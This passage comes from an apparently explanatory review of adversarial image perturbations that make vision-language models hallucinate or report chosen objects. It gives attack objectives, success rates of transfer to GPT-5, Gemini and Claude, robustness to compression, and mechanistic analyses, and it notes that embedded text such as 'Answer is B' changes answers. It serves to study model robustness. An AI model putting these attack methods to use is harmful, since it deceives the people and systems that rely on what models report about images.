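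Wang and colleagues compute a pattern that encourages a sink to form. In each round, the model describes the current image. The program then picks the token s in that description whose internal state is most similar to the average state of the input, which includes both the image and the prompt. It adjusts the pixels to reduce

Σ −log a(t, s) + α · max(0, σ − cos(h_s, h̄)),

where the sum runs over the tokens t written after s. Here a(t, s) is the attention weight that t gives to s, h_s is the internal state of s at a middle layer, and h̄ is the average state of the input.

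The first term shrinks as later tokens attend more to s. The second makes s resemble a rough summary of the input, and it drops to zero once the similarity reaches a preset level σ. The constant α sets the balance between the two. The formula has no term for a false object. The idea is to make later words depend mainly on a comma and its blurred summary of the scene, and therefore less on the image itself.

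In one example, LLaVA-1.5 first described a man sitting at a table with a bowl of cereal. During the search, the chosen token changed from the word "items" to a punctuation mark, and by step 18 the model described a woman holding a box of cereal.

Wang and colleagues tested four open models from 2023 on photographs with detailed human annotations. Each model described every photograph, and GPT-4 compared each sentence with the annotations.

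| Sentences with hallucinations | Clean image | Computed pattern, 8/255 | Random noise, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9% | 66.8% | 60.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6% | 65.1% | 57.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1% | 64.6% | 58.7% |
| Shikra | 53.0% | 56.3% | 51.8% |

The paper highlights that up to 75.7% of the words in a response were hallucinated. This was LLaVA-1.5's rate at 5/255, compared with 71.7% on clean images. The number of hallucinated words per description fell from 79 to 75 because the descriptions became shorter.

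The effect appears to be real but small. Across four models and three budgets (2, 5 and 8/255), the computed patterns raised the share of hallucinated sentences in all twelve cases, by an average of 3.7 percentage points. Random noise of the same size raised it in five cases and lowered it in seven, with an average change of almost zero. Single results are not very reliable, though, since noise of 2/255 raised MiniGPT-4's rate by 5.2 points, nearly as much as the best computed pattern did.

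Patterns computed on one model also affected others, but unevenly. Those from LLaVA-1.5 raised Shikra's rate by 10.9 points, more than twice as much as patterns computed on Shikra itself did. The two models use the same type of CLIP encoder, which may partly explain this effect. Patterns from InstructBLIP left LLaVA-1.5's rate almost unchanged. In two closed models of the time, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the share of hallucinated words rose by 3.4 and 5.3 points.

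The largest increases came when a model was using a method meant to reduce hallucination. One such method, OPERA, discourages sink-like attention during text generation, which is the behaviour that the adversarial pattern exploits. OPERA cut MiniGPT-4's hallucination rate on clean images from 58.1% to 43.7%, but adding a pattern of 5/255 raised it to 60.8% with OPERA still in use.

### Replacing one object with another

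Newer work shows that a pattern can make a recent model report a chosen object at budgets that earlier targeted methods handled badly. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, call their method TokRA. Like VHExpansion, it measures cosine similarity at the connector, but it compares the altered image with a target picture instead of the original. For each position i in the grid, it tries to raise

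cos(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x_target)),

and it averages the result over all positions. The embeddings in the top left corner of the dog photograph thus move towards those in the top left corner of the cat photograph, and so on across the picture. In Qwen3-VL, the method does this for the main connector and for the three extra ones. Since the two pictures differ from the outset, the search also avoids VHExpansion's flat starting point.

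Zhang and colleagues made 469 pairs of COCO photographs from 102 categories, whose subjects ranged from closely related to entirely unrelated. A replacement counted as complete only if the model named the target as the main object, answered "yes" when asked whether the target was in the image, and answered "no" when asked about the original subject. Each question was asked in a new conversation, and GPT-5.6 Sol marked the answers.

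| Budget | Qwen3-VL-8B: "yes" to the target | Qwen3-VL-8B: complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: "yes" to the target | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: complete replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 96.4% | 66.1% |

The "yes" columns are the most direct measure of false reports in these studies, because the question has the same form as POPE's. At 4/255, both models confirmed the chosen object about four times in five. Some of those answers may have other causes, such as a real object of the target category in the background. However, Qwen3-VL still said "yes" to the target in 8.1% of pairs under a method that hardly affected it, so the perturbation accounts for most of the 80.6%.

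The gap between the columns arises because making a model report the target and making it stop reporting the original subject are separate tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared TokRA with a method that optimises the model's answer to a single question so that it names the target. That method often made Qwen3-VL confirm the target, but the model usually still confirmed the original subject too, and complete replacements stayed at around 24% even at 16/255. At the same 16/255, a modified version of another method, PA-Attack, made the model deny the original subject in 31% of pairs, but the model named the target in fewer than 1%.

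PA-Attack's failure at small budgets may be weak evidence against the idea behind it, because its step size was fixed at 4/255. At budgets up to 4/255, a single step could use up the entire allowance. TokRA's results can also be improved: when Zhang and colleagues aligned only Qwen3-VL's three extra connectors and ignored the main one, complete replacements at 4/255 rose from 38.2% to 50.1%.

In many cases the model combined the two pictures, which Zhang and colleagues call semantic fusion. In one complete replacement, it described the target's tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the dog photograph. They also altered short videos, and a budget of 1/255 completely replaced the subject in 35.9% of 128 pairs. A targeted perturbation can also make a model report something that is in neither source. One of the altered videos mixed a film scene with someone peeling potatoes, and when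 asked for the main object or activity, the model answered "banana".

Zhang and colleagues report no results for LLaVA-1.5 because TokRA's search did not converge for that model within the 500 steps allowed. This was unexpected, since LLaVA-1.5 was among the easiest models to disrupt in VHExpansion. A model that is easy to make answer wrongly isn't necessarily easy to steer towards a chosen answer with the same method. The results for the other two models depend on a single automated judge, which Zhang and colleagues did not check against human judgments.

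### Hiding an object without an invention in its place

If a pattern hides an object, the model may report something else that isn't there. In *Do Not Leave a Gap*, Guesmi and Shafique (2026) masked or blurred the chickens in a photograph taken near a fence, and models reported dogs or cows. They attribute such errors to the gap that masking leaves in the embeddings, and propose making the object's embeddings resemble those of the background instead.

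The search is designed to match the mean and spread of the object's embeddings to those of the background, and to move each of the object's embeddings towards a weighted mixture of background embeddings. It is also designed to leave the background's embeddings unchanged and keep the pixel pattern smooth. In an image of a person among pigeons, a rival method that suppresses attention to the object led InstructBLIP to add a fire hydrant to the scene and describe it as an abstract painting. With the new method, the description still included the pigeons and the park bench but not the person.

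Guesmi and Shafique tested three older models on ImageNet and COCO photographs. They counted an object as hallucinated if it was new in the caption and a separate object detector did not find it in the image.

| InstructBLIP | Object hidden, ImageNet | Hallucination rate, ImageNet | Object hidden, COCO | Hallucination rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking the object | 100% | 0.59 | 100% | 0.63 |
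| Suppressing attention | 93% | 0.43 | 80% | 0.58 |
| Matching the background | 92% | 0.19 | 89% | 0.23 |

BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 gave similar results, with rates of 0.14 to 0.21 for the new method. Even by these figures, about one object in six was invented, although the paper's title describes the concealment as free of hallucination. In a coral reef scene, the model reported a sea urchin that wasn't there in place of the hidden object. Guesmi and Shafique regard this as a plausible substitution.

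The hallucination rates also look suspicious. In 23 of the paper's 24 main results for altered images, the rate is exactly 1 minus preservation, a separate measure of the share of objects in the original caption that remain in the new one. The definitions don't require this. If a caption loses one of five objects and gains none, preservation is 0.8 and the hallucination rate should be 0, not 0.2. The published rates may therefore count lost objects, including the hidden one, rather than invented ones. The paper's ablation study lists rates as low as 0.08 for the same method on InstructBLIP, and those do not follow the pattern.

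The perturbation budget was 0.2, or 51/255, more than six times VHExpansion's. The examples are good evidence that how an object is hidden affects what the model hallucinates. The size of the improvement is much less certain, and it may not hold at 8/255.

### Transfer to closed models

Every test above requires access to the model's parameters, except the attention-sink method's test on two closed models. To attack closed models, researchers compute a pattern on open ones and rely on it to work on the closed ones too. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested this approach on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 100 pairs of unrelated pictures. They compared two earlier methods, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, with two versions of their own method, VISTA. VISTA-Proxy uses only open models to make the image, while VISTA-Victim also uses replies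 from the closed model under test.

A language model scored how similar the closed model's caption for the altered image was to its caption for the target picture. A score of at least 0.3 out of 1 counted as success.

| Success at 16/255 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA-Proxy | 93% | 81% | 64% |
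| VISTA-Victim | 97% | 85% | 70% |

With 100 pairs, the differences between methods on GPT-5 and Gemini are too small to mean much. On Claude, VISTA-Proxy's improvement over M-Attack and FOA-Attack is far larger than chance would explain, so Claude's resistance to those earlier methods was partly due to their limitations. Extended thinking made little difference, as VISTA-Proxy still succeeded on 60% of the images when Claude used it.

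The success rates depend heavily on the budget and on the meaning of "success".

| VISTA-Victim | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255, similarity at least 0.3 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255, similarity at least 0.3 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255, similarity at least 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 16/255, similarity at least 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 16/255, similarity at least 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
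| 16/255, all three target keywords in the caption | 22% | 17% | 13% |

The 0.3 threshold agrees well with human judgement. Three people rated 300 of VISTA-Proxy's results without seeing the scores, and by majority vote they accepted 77.7% as matching the target, compared with 79.3% for the automated test. Unrelated captions also rarely reach 0.3, since an older method that hardly works scored between 0% and 4%. The stricter rows show that the models usually reported the general subject of the target picture but seldom its details.

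Transfer attacks need a larger perturbation budget than white-box attacks. With white-box access to Qwen3-VL, TokRA completely replaced the subject in 38.2% of pairs at 4/255. At the same budget, the transfer attacks in VISTA-Victim succeeded 26% of the time on GPT-5, by an easier standard, and almost never on Claude. Transfer works well at 16/255, but viewers in the experiments described earlier noticed many of the patterns at that budget.

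Open models were not consistently easier targets. VISTA-Proxy succeeded on 53% of images with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 81% with LLaVA-1.5, both below its rate for GPT-5. The LLaVA-1.5 result isn't a clean test of transfer, because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy computed the patterns on a set of encoders that includes the version of CLIP LLaVA-1.5 uses.

They also uploaded 100 VISTA-Proxy images by hand to the three companies' ordinary web interfaces and report 92% success overall. That is higher than the 79.3% average in the main test, and they don't explain the difference or how they selected the images. The result suggests that the websites' processing did not remove the patterns, but 92% is a poor estimate of how often such images work.

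### Compression and resizing

Images are often compressed or resized before they reach a model, and either step could destroy a faint pattern. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy processed 50 of their altered images in several ways and showed them to GPT-4o and GPT-5.

| Processing after the pattern was added | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 90% | 96% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 94% | 90% |
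| JPEG, quality 70 | 92% | 92% |
| Resizing to 512 by 512 pixels | 92% | 96% |
| Resizing to 768 by 768 pixels | 90% | 94% |
| Gaussian noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median filter | 78% | 64% |
| Averaging neighbouring pixels | 62% | 56% |

Each image accounts for two percentage points, so the differences between the JPEG and resizing rows could be due to chance. The patterns still worked after mild compression. Noise and smoothing weakened them, but they still succeeded on more than half of the images.

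The test left out harsher image changes. Its lowest JPEG quality was 70, which discards much less than VHExpansion's setting of 30. Both resizing steps enlarged the images, which were originally 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking merges neighbouring pixels and would probably damage the adversarial pattern more. The test also left out Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of the three closed models.

These results also may not apply to patterns made for one model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy computed their patterns on eight encoders at once, with a budget of 16/255. Zhang and colleagues deliberately did not try to make their patterns survive processing. They saved their images losslessly at the exact size the model uses and did not test compression.

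When an adversarial pattern fails, the model may still describe the picture incorrectly. After averaging, 44% of the images no longer made GPT-5 describe the target, but the measure doesn't show whether it described the original subject, gave a vague caption or named something found in neither picture. To learn whether compression removes the hallucination or only changes it, a tester would also have to ask about the original picture.

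## Why can a change that people barely notice alter what a model reports?

The effect of a small change in the pixels can grow, shrink or disappear in the encoder, in the connector or when the language model selects the words of its answer.

Researchers have four main explanations of why everyday changes alter answers:

- the image falls differently on the grid of patches;
- coarse and fine detail no longer fit together;
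- the embeddings are unstable, so a slight change moves them a long way;
- the change removes a detail, and the language model fills the gap with whatever its training makes likely.

Much of the evidence is correlational. Researchers measure something inside the model and find that it changes when the answers do. A stronger test is to alter one part of the process, leave the rest alone and see whether the answer changes.

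### How the image falls on the patch grid

The encoder's first layer handles each patch separately. In LLaVA-1.5, it multiplies a patch's 588 pixel values by a table of weights, and later layers mix information between patches. Suppose the edge between a white wall and a grey door falls exactly between two patches, so the left patch is all white and the right patch is all grey. If the picture moves four pixels to the right, the right patch has four white columns and ten grey ones, so it now contains the edge.

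*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) measured this effect with grids of coloured squares. Every image was 512 by 512 pixels, and the encoders of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B cut it into patches of 16 by 16. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained a small network, called a probe, to recover each square's colour from the embeddings.

A grid of 32 by 32 squares puts one square in each patch, and both probes recovered every colour. Accuracy generally fell as the grid got denser, but it had a local peak at 48 by 48, where squares and patches line up at every second patch boundary. At 64 by 64, accuracy was lower than at nearby sizes that line up less well. The probes did best on squares well inside a patch and worse on those that touched or crossed a boundary, and every square touches one at 64 by 64.

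*Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes the opposite effect. Models had to count the squares in a grid, and their accuracy collapsed at regular intervals of square size, when the edges of the squares lined up with the patch boundaries. The two results are compatible because this alignment fills each patch with a single colour, which is ideal for reading that colour but leaves no edge inside the patch to count.

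Both studies changed the alignment deliberately, so the evidence is experimental. But both used artificial grids, and the probes in *Grid2Matrix* had trouble only with squares smaller than a patch. The effect could plausibly hide a thin line or a distant bird, but it is unlikely to hide a dog that fills a third of the picture.

The evidence from photographs is less direct. Saxena and colleagues found that mild glass blur and resampling did more harm than much stronger changes in brightness, and they connect this to the use of patches. But those changes also blur edges and add artefacts, so the patch grid may not be the cause. A better test would shift the same photograph by half a patch and by a whole patch. If the grid causes the effect, the half-patch shift should change more answers. For Qwen3-VL, the test would also need to account for how the connector merges patches.

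### Coarse and fine detail

An image can also be described as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies carry sharp edges and fine texture. Each wave has a strength and a phase, which is its position. A wrap-around sideways shift changes only the phases.

Wani and colleagues suggest that everyday changes cause errors by disturbing how the coarse and fine waves line up. The rival view is that models rely mainly on coarse detail. If so, disturbing only the fine detail should have little effect. The researchers ran three experiments with Qwen3-VL-2B on 400 SEED-Bench questions.

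In the first test, they added random noise containing only low frequencies, only high frequencies or both, at strengths from 1/255 to 16/255. Each kind of noise changed about half the answers. That figure is hard to believe, because ordinary Gaussian noise changed 2.9% of the answers in the same paper's test on 100 other images, and VHExpansion's stronger noise had little effect on most models. The comparison between frequencies may also be uneven, since removing a band from random noise weakens it and the paper describes no step to restore its strength.

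In the second experiment, Wani and colleagues removed either the high or the low frequencies, varied the cutoff and recorded the smallest cutoff at which each answer changed. Both kinds of removal changed answers. They note that answers changed at smaller cutoffs when the high frequencies were removed, and take this as a sign that models depend on fine detail. But those changes are unsurprising, because removing the high frequencies at a small cutoff leaves only the blurriest part of the picture.

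The third experiment is the most convincing. They computed adversarial patterns with a budget of 8/255 and restricted each pattern to one band.

| Pattern | Attack success | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All frequencies | 81.3% | 95.3% |
| Low frequencies only | 79.0% | 95.5% |
| High frequencies only | 82.3% | 94.8% |

A pattern made only of fine detail can therefore change almost every answer, which is strong evidence against the view that only coarse detail matters. This result doesn't show that misalignment between the bands causes the errors from a shift or a rotation. Testing that would require changing the phases while keeping the strengths the same, which none of the three experiments did.

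Wani and colleagues also measured how much neighbouring patches differ, using Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between the embeddings of adjacent patches. They report larger energy changes when the answer flipped, but for rotation the average change was slightly smaller in those cases (−66.8, against −72.7 overall). The standard deviations were around 100, so the measure poorly separates answers that flipped from those that didn't. They reasonably describe their analysis as diagnostic rather than mechanistic.

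### Why a computed pattern does more than stronger noise

Noise can have a large total size and still have little effect, because its contributions mostly cancel. A linear model shows by how much. Suppose some output, such as the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", responds linearly to the pixels. A change δ then shifts the output by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ,

where w is a list of weights, one for each pixel value.

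As in FGSM, a computed pattern gives every δ the full size ε and the same sign as its weight, so every term is positive and the total shift is

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

With random noise of standard deviation σ, about half the terms are positive and half are negative. The typical shift, measured as a standard deviation, is

σ · √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²),

which is σ times the length of w.

If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s, the sum of their sizes is about 0.80 · n · s and the length of w is about √n · s. The ratio of the two shifts is then

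(ε/σ) · 0.80 · √n.

A 336 by 336 pixel image has n = 338,688 values, so √n is about 582. For ε = 8/255 and σ = 0.08, the ratio of the pattern's effect to the noise's typical effect is 0.39 × 0.80 × 582, or about 180. If VHExpansion's noise typically moved the output by 0.01, the pattern would move it by 1.8, even though the noise changes the pixels more.

The ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixel values because each value can contribute a little in the chosen direction. An image with a quarter of the width and height would have a ratio of about 45. Goodfellow and colleagues made essentially this argument in 2014.

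Real models depart from this argument in several ways. Their weights may be very uneven. If only 1% of the pixel values mattered, and their weights followed the same bell curve, the ratio would fall from 180 to 18. The weights are also gradients, which change as the image changes, so doubling the budget doesn't double the effect. I-FGSM did most of its damage to LLaVA-1.5 within a budget of 4/255. The argument also can't describe the start of VHExpansion's search, where the cosine has zero slope.

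*Beyond False Stability* (2026) reports that adding random noise to an image can undo the effect of an adversarial pattern. This is another departure from a linear model, in which the two shifts would simply add up and noise could not undo the pattern. As uniform noise increased from 4/255 to 48/255, the embeddings of adversarial images moved towards those of clean images with the same noise. Averaged over eight datasets, accuracy on adversarial images rose sharply, while accuracy on clean images fell only gradually. The pattern's effect apparently depends on a precise arrangement of pixel values that noise disrupts. This fits the earlier transfer tests, in which noise weakened the effect of altered images on GPT-5.

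The calculation concerns a continuous output, so a shift 180 times as large doesn't cause 180 times as many wrong answers. In VHExpansion's results, I-FGSM lowered symmetric accuracy about ten times as much as noise did.

### Do unstable embeddings cause hallucinations?

If a slight change moves an embedding a long way, the language model receives a noticeably different input. Sarker and colleagues give a bound on how much this can matter. Let z be the embedding of one version of an image, z′ that of another, and H a fixed set of responses that count as hallucinations. Then

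|P(H | z) − P(H | z′)| ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖.

The probability of a hallucination can change by at most L times the distance that the embedding moves, where the constant L limits how quickly the language model's probabilities for whole responses can change with the embedding. In this result, z′ is the average embedding over many altered versions of the image.

For example, if L is 2 and the embedding moves by 0.05, the probability can change by at most 10 percentage points. If L is 100, the bound is 500 points, which is no restriction. The proof holds for any finite L, including values far too large to give a useful bound. L may also be much larger for a long description than for a yes/no answer, because the wording of a description can change in many more places.

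The bound doesn't determine which way the probability moves, so an unstable embedding could reduce hallucinations as easily as increase them. Stability also doesn't prevent errors, since a model that ignored the image would be perfectly stable and could still hallucinate every time. Sarker and colleagues make a similar point, noting that the result limits how far hallucination can shift but doesn't guarantee that it falls.

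When Sarker and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.6, its image embeddings became more spread out as the hallucination rate rose. This is a correlation, and the loss of visual evidence alone could explain the rise in hallucinations. They then trained the model to produce more stable embeddings, and it hallucinated less often. This intervention is evidence that stability matters, but the same stage of training also pushed the model's text away from hallucinated captions, so stable embeddings may explain only part of the improvement.

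The direction in which the model's internal state moves seems to matter, as well as the distance. Jung and colleagues found that alterations that changed an answer moved the internal state no further than alterations that didn't. They therefore estimated the eight main directions of movement in cases where the answer changed, and weakened the internal state's components along those directions while Gemma 3 12B was answering. They scored this method on whether it restored the changed answers and left the others alone.

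On robot scenes with exposure shifts, the score was 73.4 out of 100, compared with 61.5 when the directions came from harmless alterations instead. The difference was much smaller on medical images, at 70.0 against 67.9. Because the experiment involves changing the model's internal state and observing its answer, the results are modest evidence that direction plays a causal role.

#### Models with a codebook

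The clearest causal evidence for instability comes from a less common type of model, which replaces each patch's embedding with the nearest entry in a fixed list called a codebook. When an embedding is almost equally close to two entries, a slight change can switch which one replaces it, and the new entry may be unrelated to the old one.

In *Where Hallucinations Live*, Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 25 models and found the same pattern of early processing in five existing models with codebooks. To test whether the codebook was responsible, they trained two new connectors, one with a codebook and one without, for LLaVA-1.6, which doesn't have one. Both were trained on the same 50,000 captioned images, but only the version with the codebook developed the pattern.

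Switching off attention in the first layer of VILA-U, one of the five models, reduced the share of objects in its descriptions that were not in the image from 10.3% to 7.1%. The same operation on Liquid, another of the five, stopped it from saying "yes" on POPE but also made all its free descriptions empty, so its lower rate of false reports doesn't mean much.

These results don't apply directly to LLaVA-1.5 or Qwen3-VL, which have no codebook. Hegde and colleagues also used strong disturbances, which reduced the cosine similarity of the embeddings to about 0.5, so their experiments don't show how often a barely visible change makes a patch switch to a different codebook entry.

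### Damage that never reaches the answer

An encoder can lose information without affecting the answer. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) added noise, blur and snow to photographs from Pascal VOC, an object recognition dataset. They trained probes to identify the main object from the outputs of the encoder and the connector, then compared the probes' predictions with the model's written answers.

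| | Encoder, clean | Encoder, loss | Connector, loss | Written answer, clean | Written answer, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8% | 6.0 points | 6.5 points | 90.2% | 2.8 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 97.3% | 7.6 points | 8.4 points | 94.1% | 6.8 points |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0% | 2.7 points | 2.7 points | 70.0% | 0.5 points |
| BLIP-2 | 98.0% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 38.0% | −0.2 points |

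The written answers lost the least accuracy in every model, and BLIP-2's improved slightly. These answers were already less accurate than the probes on clean images, so some of the information that the damage removed wasn't helping the models to answer. BLIP-2, the extreme case, answered 62% of the questions wrongly on clean images, so only the other 38% of its answers could become wrong. Chandhok and colleagues don't take the small losses as a sign of a robust language model.

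The probes may overstate how much information the encoder loses. The researchers probably trained them only on clean images, so a probe could fail because blur had shifted the embeddings away from those it was trained on, even if the information was still there. In the table, the connector adds 0.8 points of loss in both LLaVA-NeXT and BLIP-2, which gives little support to Chandhok and colleagues' suggestion that the simple connectors in the LLaVA models are less robust than those in the BLIP models.

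On clean images, the difference in accuracy between a probe on the image encoder and the model's written answers depends heavily on the question. When identifying dog breeds, a probe on LLaVA-1.5's encoder was right 91.9% of the time, while the written answers were right 19.9% of the time. When counting one to four objects in synthetic pictures, the probe scored 93.0% and the written answers 81.0%. The written answers were more accurate on the position of one object relative to another, scoring 63.0% compared with 50.2% for the probe.

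That last result reveals a weakness in the method. The language model receives the image only through the encoder, so the information it used to answer correctly must have been in the encoder's output. The probe probably missed it because Chandhok and colleagues first averaged the embeddings of all patches, which discards much of the information about where things are.

*Grid2Matrix* shows an even larger gap in newer models. When Qwen3-VL-8B had to write out the colours of a 12 by 12 grid as numbers, it got 35.0% of the squares right, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three colours. The probe on its encoder made no errors on a grid with seven times as many squares. GPT-5-mini reproduced 97.3% of the 6 by 6 grids without an error but none of the 9 by 9 grids.

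Some of this gap comes from the answer format, which requires the model to write 144 numbers in the right order. In the two open models, errors became more common towards the right and bottom of the grid, which Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute to the models losing their place.

A probe also can't show that the language model uses the information the probe finds. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) tested this with activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another and check whether the answer changes. The middle layers of three models contained answers that the models didn't give, but copying those layers' values did not reliably change the output. Only one component, an attention head in InternVL3, had a clear causal effect, and it didn't contain the answer. Finding the right answer somewhere in a model is therefore weak evidence about why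 the model gave a wrong one.

#### Following a pattern through the language model

Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, traced a computed pattern beyond the connector. They altered 200 COCO photographs with a budget of 16/255 to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B write "A coconut." "Coconut" appeared in the descriptions of 38 of them. At each layer, they converted the model's internal values into a ranking of its 152,064 possible tokens and recorded where "coconut" ranked.

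| Change in the rank of "coconut" | At the connector | At the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 38 photographs where the attack worked | 5,724 places higher | 3,754 places higher |
| 50 photographs that resisted it | 3,619 places higher | 1,580 places lower |

Arokiaraj and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the pattern affects the encoder about equally in all photographs, and that the language model then amplifies the effect in some and suppresses it in others. The advantage of "coconut" shrank in both groups, so by this measure the language model did not amplify the effect in either. The connector's output also moved over 50% farther in the group where the attack worked than in the other group. Comparing the groups isn't a fair test of the encoder's role anyway, because the researchers sorted the photographs partly by how well the search had succeeded against the encoder.

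Another result looks like an error. Once the model had written "A", the word "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th for all 200 photographs, with or without the pattern. Different photographs should give at least slightly different probabilities, so the image may not have been part of that calculation. Arokiaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and covers one model and one target. It is compatible with a language model being able to resist a disturbed image, but doesn't establish it.

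Adding text to an image gives cleaner evidence that the language model matters. Wani and colleagues placed a box on SEED-Bench images and varied its contents. An empty box changed 4.3% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers, random letters changed 6.4%, and an instruction such as "Answer is B" changed 19.2%. The boxes had the same size and position, so the meaning of the text must account for most of the difference between random letters and an instruction.

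### Filling gaps from language habits

A language model learns from its training text which words usually go together. If a blurred object is next to a keyboard, "mouse" is a likely word whether or not the image shows one. On this account, an everyday change causes a hallucination by weakening the evidence in the image until these word associations determine the answer.

Visual contrastive decoding, a method from 2024, uses noise to expose such habits. At each step, the model computes scores for the next word twice, once with the original image and once with a heavily distorted copy. A word that scores just as well with the distorted copy probably owes little to the image. The method therefore combines the two scores as

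(1 + α) · (score with the original) − α · (score with the distorted copy),

where α sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose a photograph shows a sofa. With the original image, the model gives "chair" a score of 2.2 and "sofa" 2.0, so it would write "chair". With the distorted copy, the score for "sofa" drops to 1.0, while the score for "chair" drops only to 2.1. For α = 1, the combined scores are 3.0 for "sofa" and 2.3 for "chair", so the model writes "sofa".

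Subtracting the scores has had mixed results. Hegde and colleagues tuned the method for VILA-U and found that it didn't reduce the number of invented objects in free descriptions. Jung and colleagues found that it restored between 42% and 66% of the answers that everyday changes had altered, but it also changed between 8% and 34% of the answers to unaltered images. Because the method affects more than false details, its successes are only indirect evidence that language habits caused the original errors.

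*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tests the conflict between image and habit more directly. Its nine models received pictures with unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and matching ordinary pictures. Copying internal values from the ordinary run into the unusual one pushed the answers away from the colour in the picture. The effect depended on where the values came from:

- values from the last token alone left 90% to 98% of the answers unchanged;
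- values from the text positions changed at most 2%;
- values from the whole sequence changed most answers;
- in three larger models, values from the image positions alone had the full effect.

This intervention shows that a model uses information at the image positions to report the unusual colour. Damage to those positions could therefore lead the model to give its habitual answer instead. But the experiment replaced one colour with a completely different one, so it doesn't show how much a faint blur would have to damage those positions to have that effect.

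Chandhok and colleagues gave Vicuna, the language model in LLaVA-1.5, questions about objects in Pascal VOC images without the images. It identified 8.7% of the objects, barely above the 6.6% expected by chance, while LLaVA-1.5 identified 90.2% with the images. Language habits therefore can't supply the right answers to these questions, but they could still lead the model to wrong ones when the image is unclear.

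Erol had GPT-4o sort the errors that two small models made on unaltered images. The most common type was usually a wrong detail about a correctly identified object, rather than a mention of something merely typical of the scene. However, GPT-4o didn't have the images, and a wrong detail can also come from learned associations, as when a model calls a blue banana yellow.

### How one word can change a long answer

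If a model always picks the most likely word as its last step, a small change in probability can reverse its answer. In a yes/no test, the model makes this choice once per question. A "yes" with a probability of 0.51 looks the same in the output as a "yes" with 0.95, but a drop of 0.02 would change only the first to "no".

A longer answer has many such points, and each chosen word becomes part of the input for the next. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-VL-8B answered a question about a robot before and after a slight exposure shift. The two answers were identical until one continued with "a new task" and the other with "another task". Either wording was reasonable, but the answers then differed in their reasoning and in their predictions of the robot's next action.

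To find out where such splits occur, Jung and colleagues measured the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens. They used cases in which an everyday change to the image had altered the final answer, across 15 combinations of model, dataset and type of change. At each step, they gave the model the same preceding text, once with the original image and once with the altered one. If the most likely next token differed, they counted a divergence, then gave both runs the same token and continued.

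Of about 90,800 tokens, 2,775 (3.1%) diverged. The margin in probability between the two leading tokens was below 0.3 for 93.0% of the diverging tokens but for only 11.7% of the others. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a tiny shift can swap two tokens with probabilities of 0.41 and 0.39, while it takes a very large shift to swap two with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05.

A token with a small margin can diverge but usually doesn't. The percentages imply that about 12,900 tokens had a margin below 0.3, and only one in five of them diverged. The researchers realigned the two texts after each divergence, so the counts don't show which divergence led to the different final answer. A direct test would force the model to use the original word at one divergence and check whether the original answer returns.

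Jung and colleagues applied their correction to the model's internal state only at uncertain steps. This worked better than correcting every step in all six of their comparisons. The result supports the idea that uncertain steps are where an answer can still change, though it doesn't identify a single decisive word.

The model's confidence on the original image poorly predicted whether its answer would change. The chance of a change stayed between 0.48 and 0.60 regardless of the original margin. This may be because long answers contain many uncertain steps. At the rate in these texts, a 100-token answer has about 14 steps with a margin below 0.3, and a slight change to the image could redirect the text at any of them.

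## What makes models less affected by altered images?

Altered images can also be used to train models. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 4,000 cases they had made from 200 originals, mixed with 4,000 ordinary examples from the model's earlier training. They fine-tuned a comparison copy on only the 200 originals and the same ordinary examples. They seem to have done this separately for each of the three test sets, since combining 200 originals from each would have produced 12,000 cases. They then tested the models on the remaining cases and on adversarially altered copies of them.

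| Symmetric accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 | Before fine-tuning | After 200 originals | After 4,000 expanded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.180 | 0.189 | 0.711 |
| MMVP | 0.207 | 0.172 | 0.343 |
| VHTest | 0.206 | 0.208 | 0.225 |

General ability fell only slightly. On MME, a broad test of vision-language models, the perception score fell from 1459.3 to 1434.4 (1.7%) and the cognition score from 335.4 to 323.9 (3.4%). Training on the originals alone caused about two thirds of the fall in the cognition score.

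### Altered images, or practice with negation?

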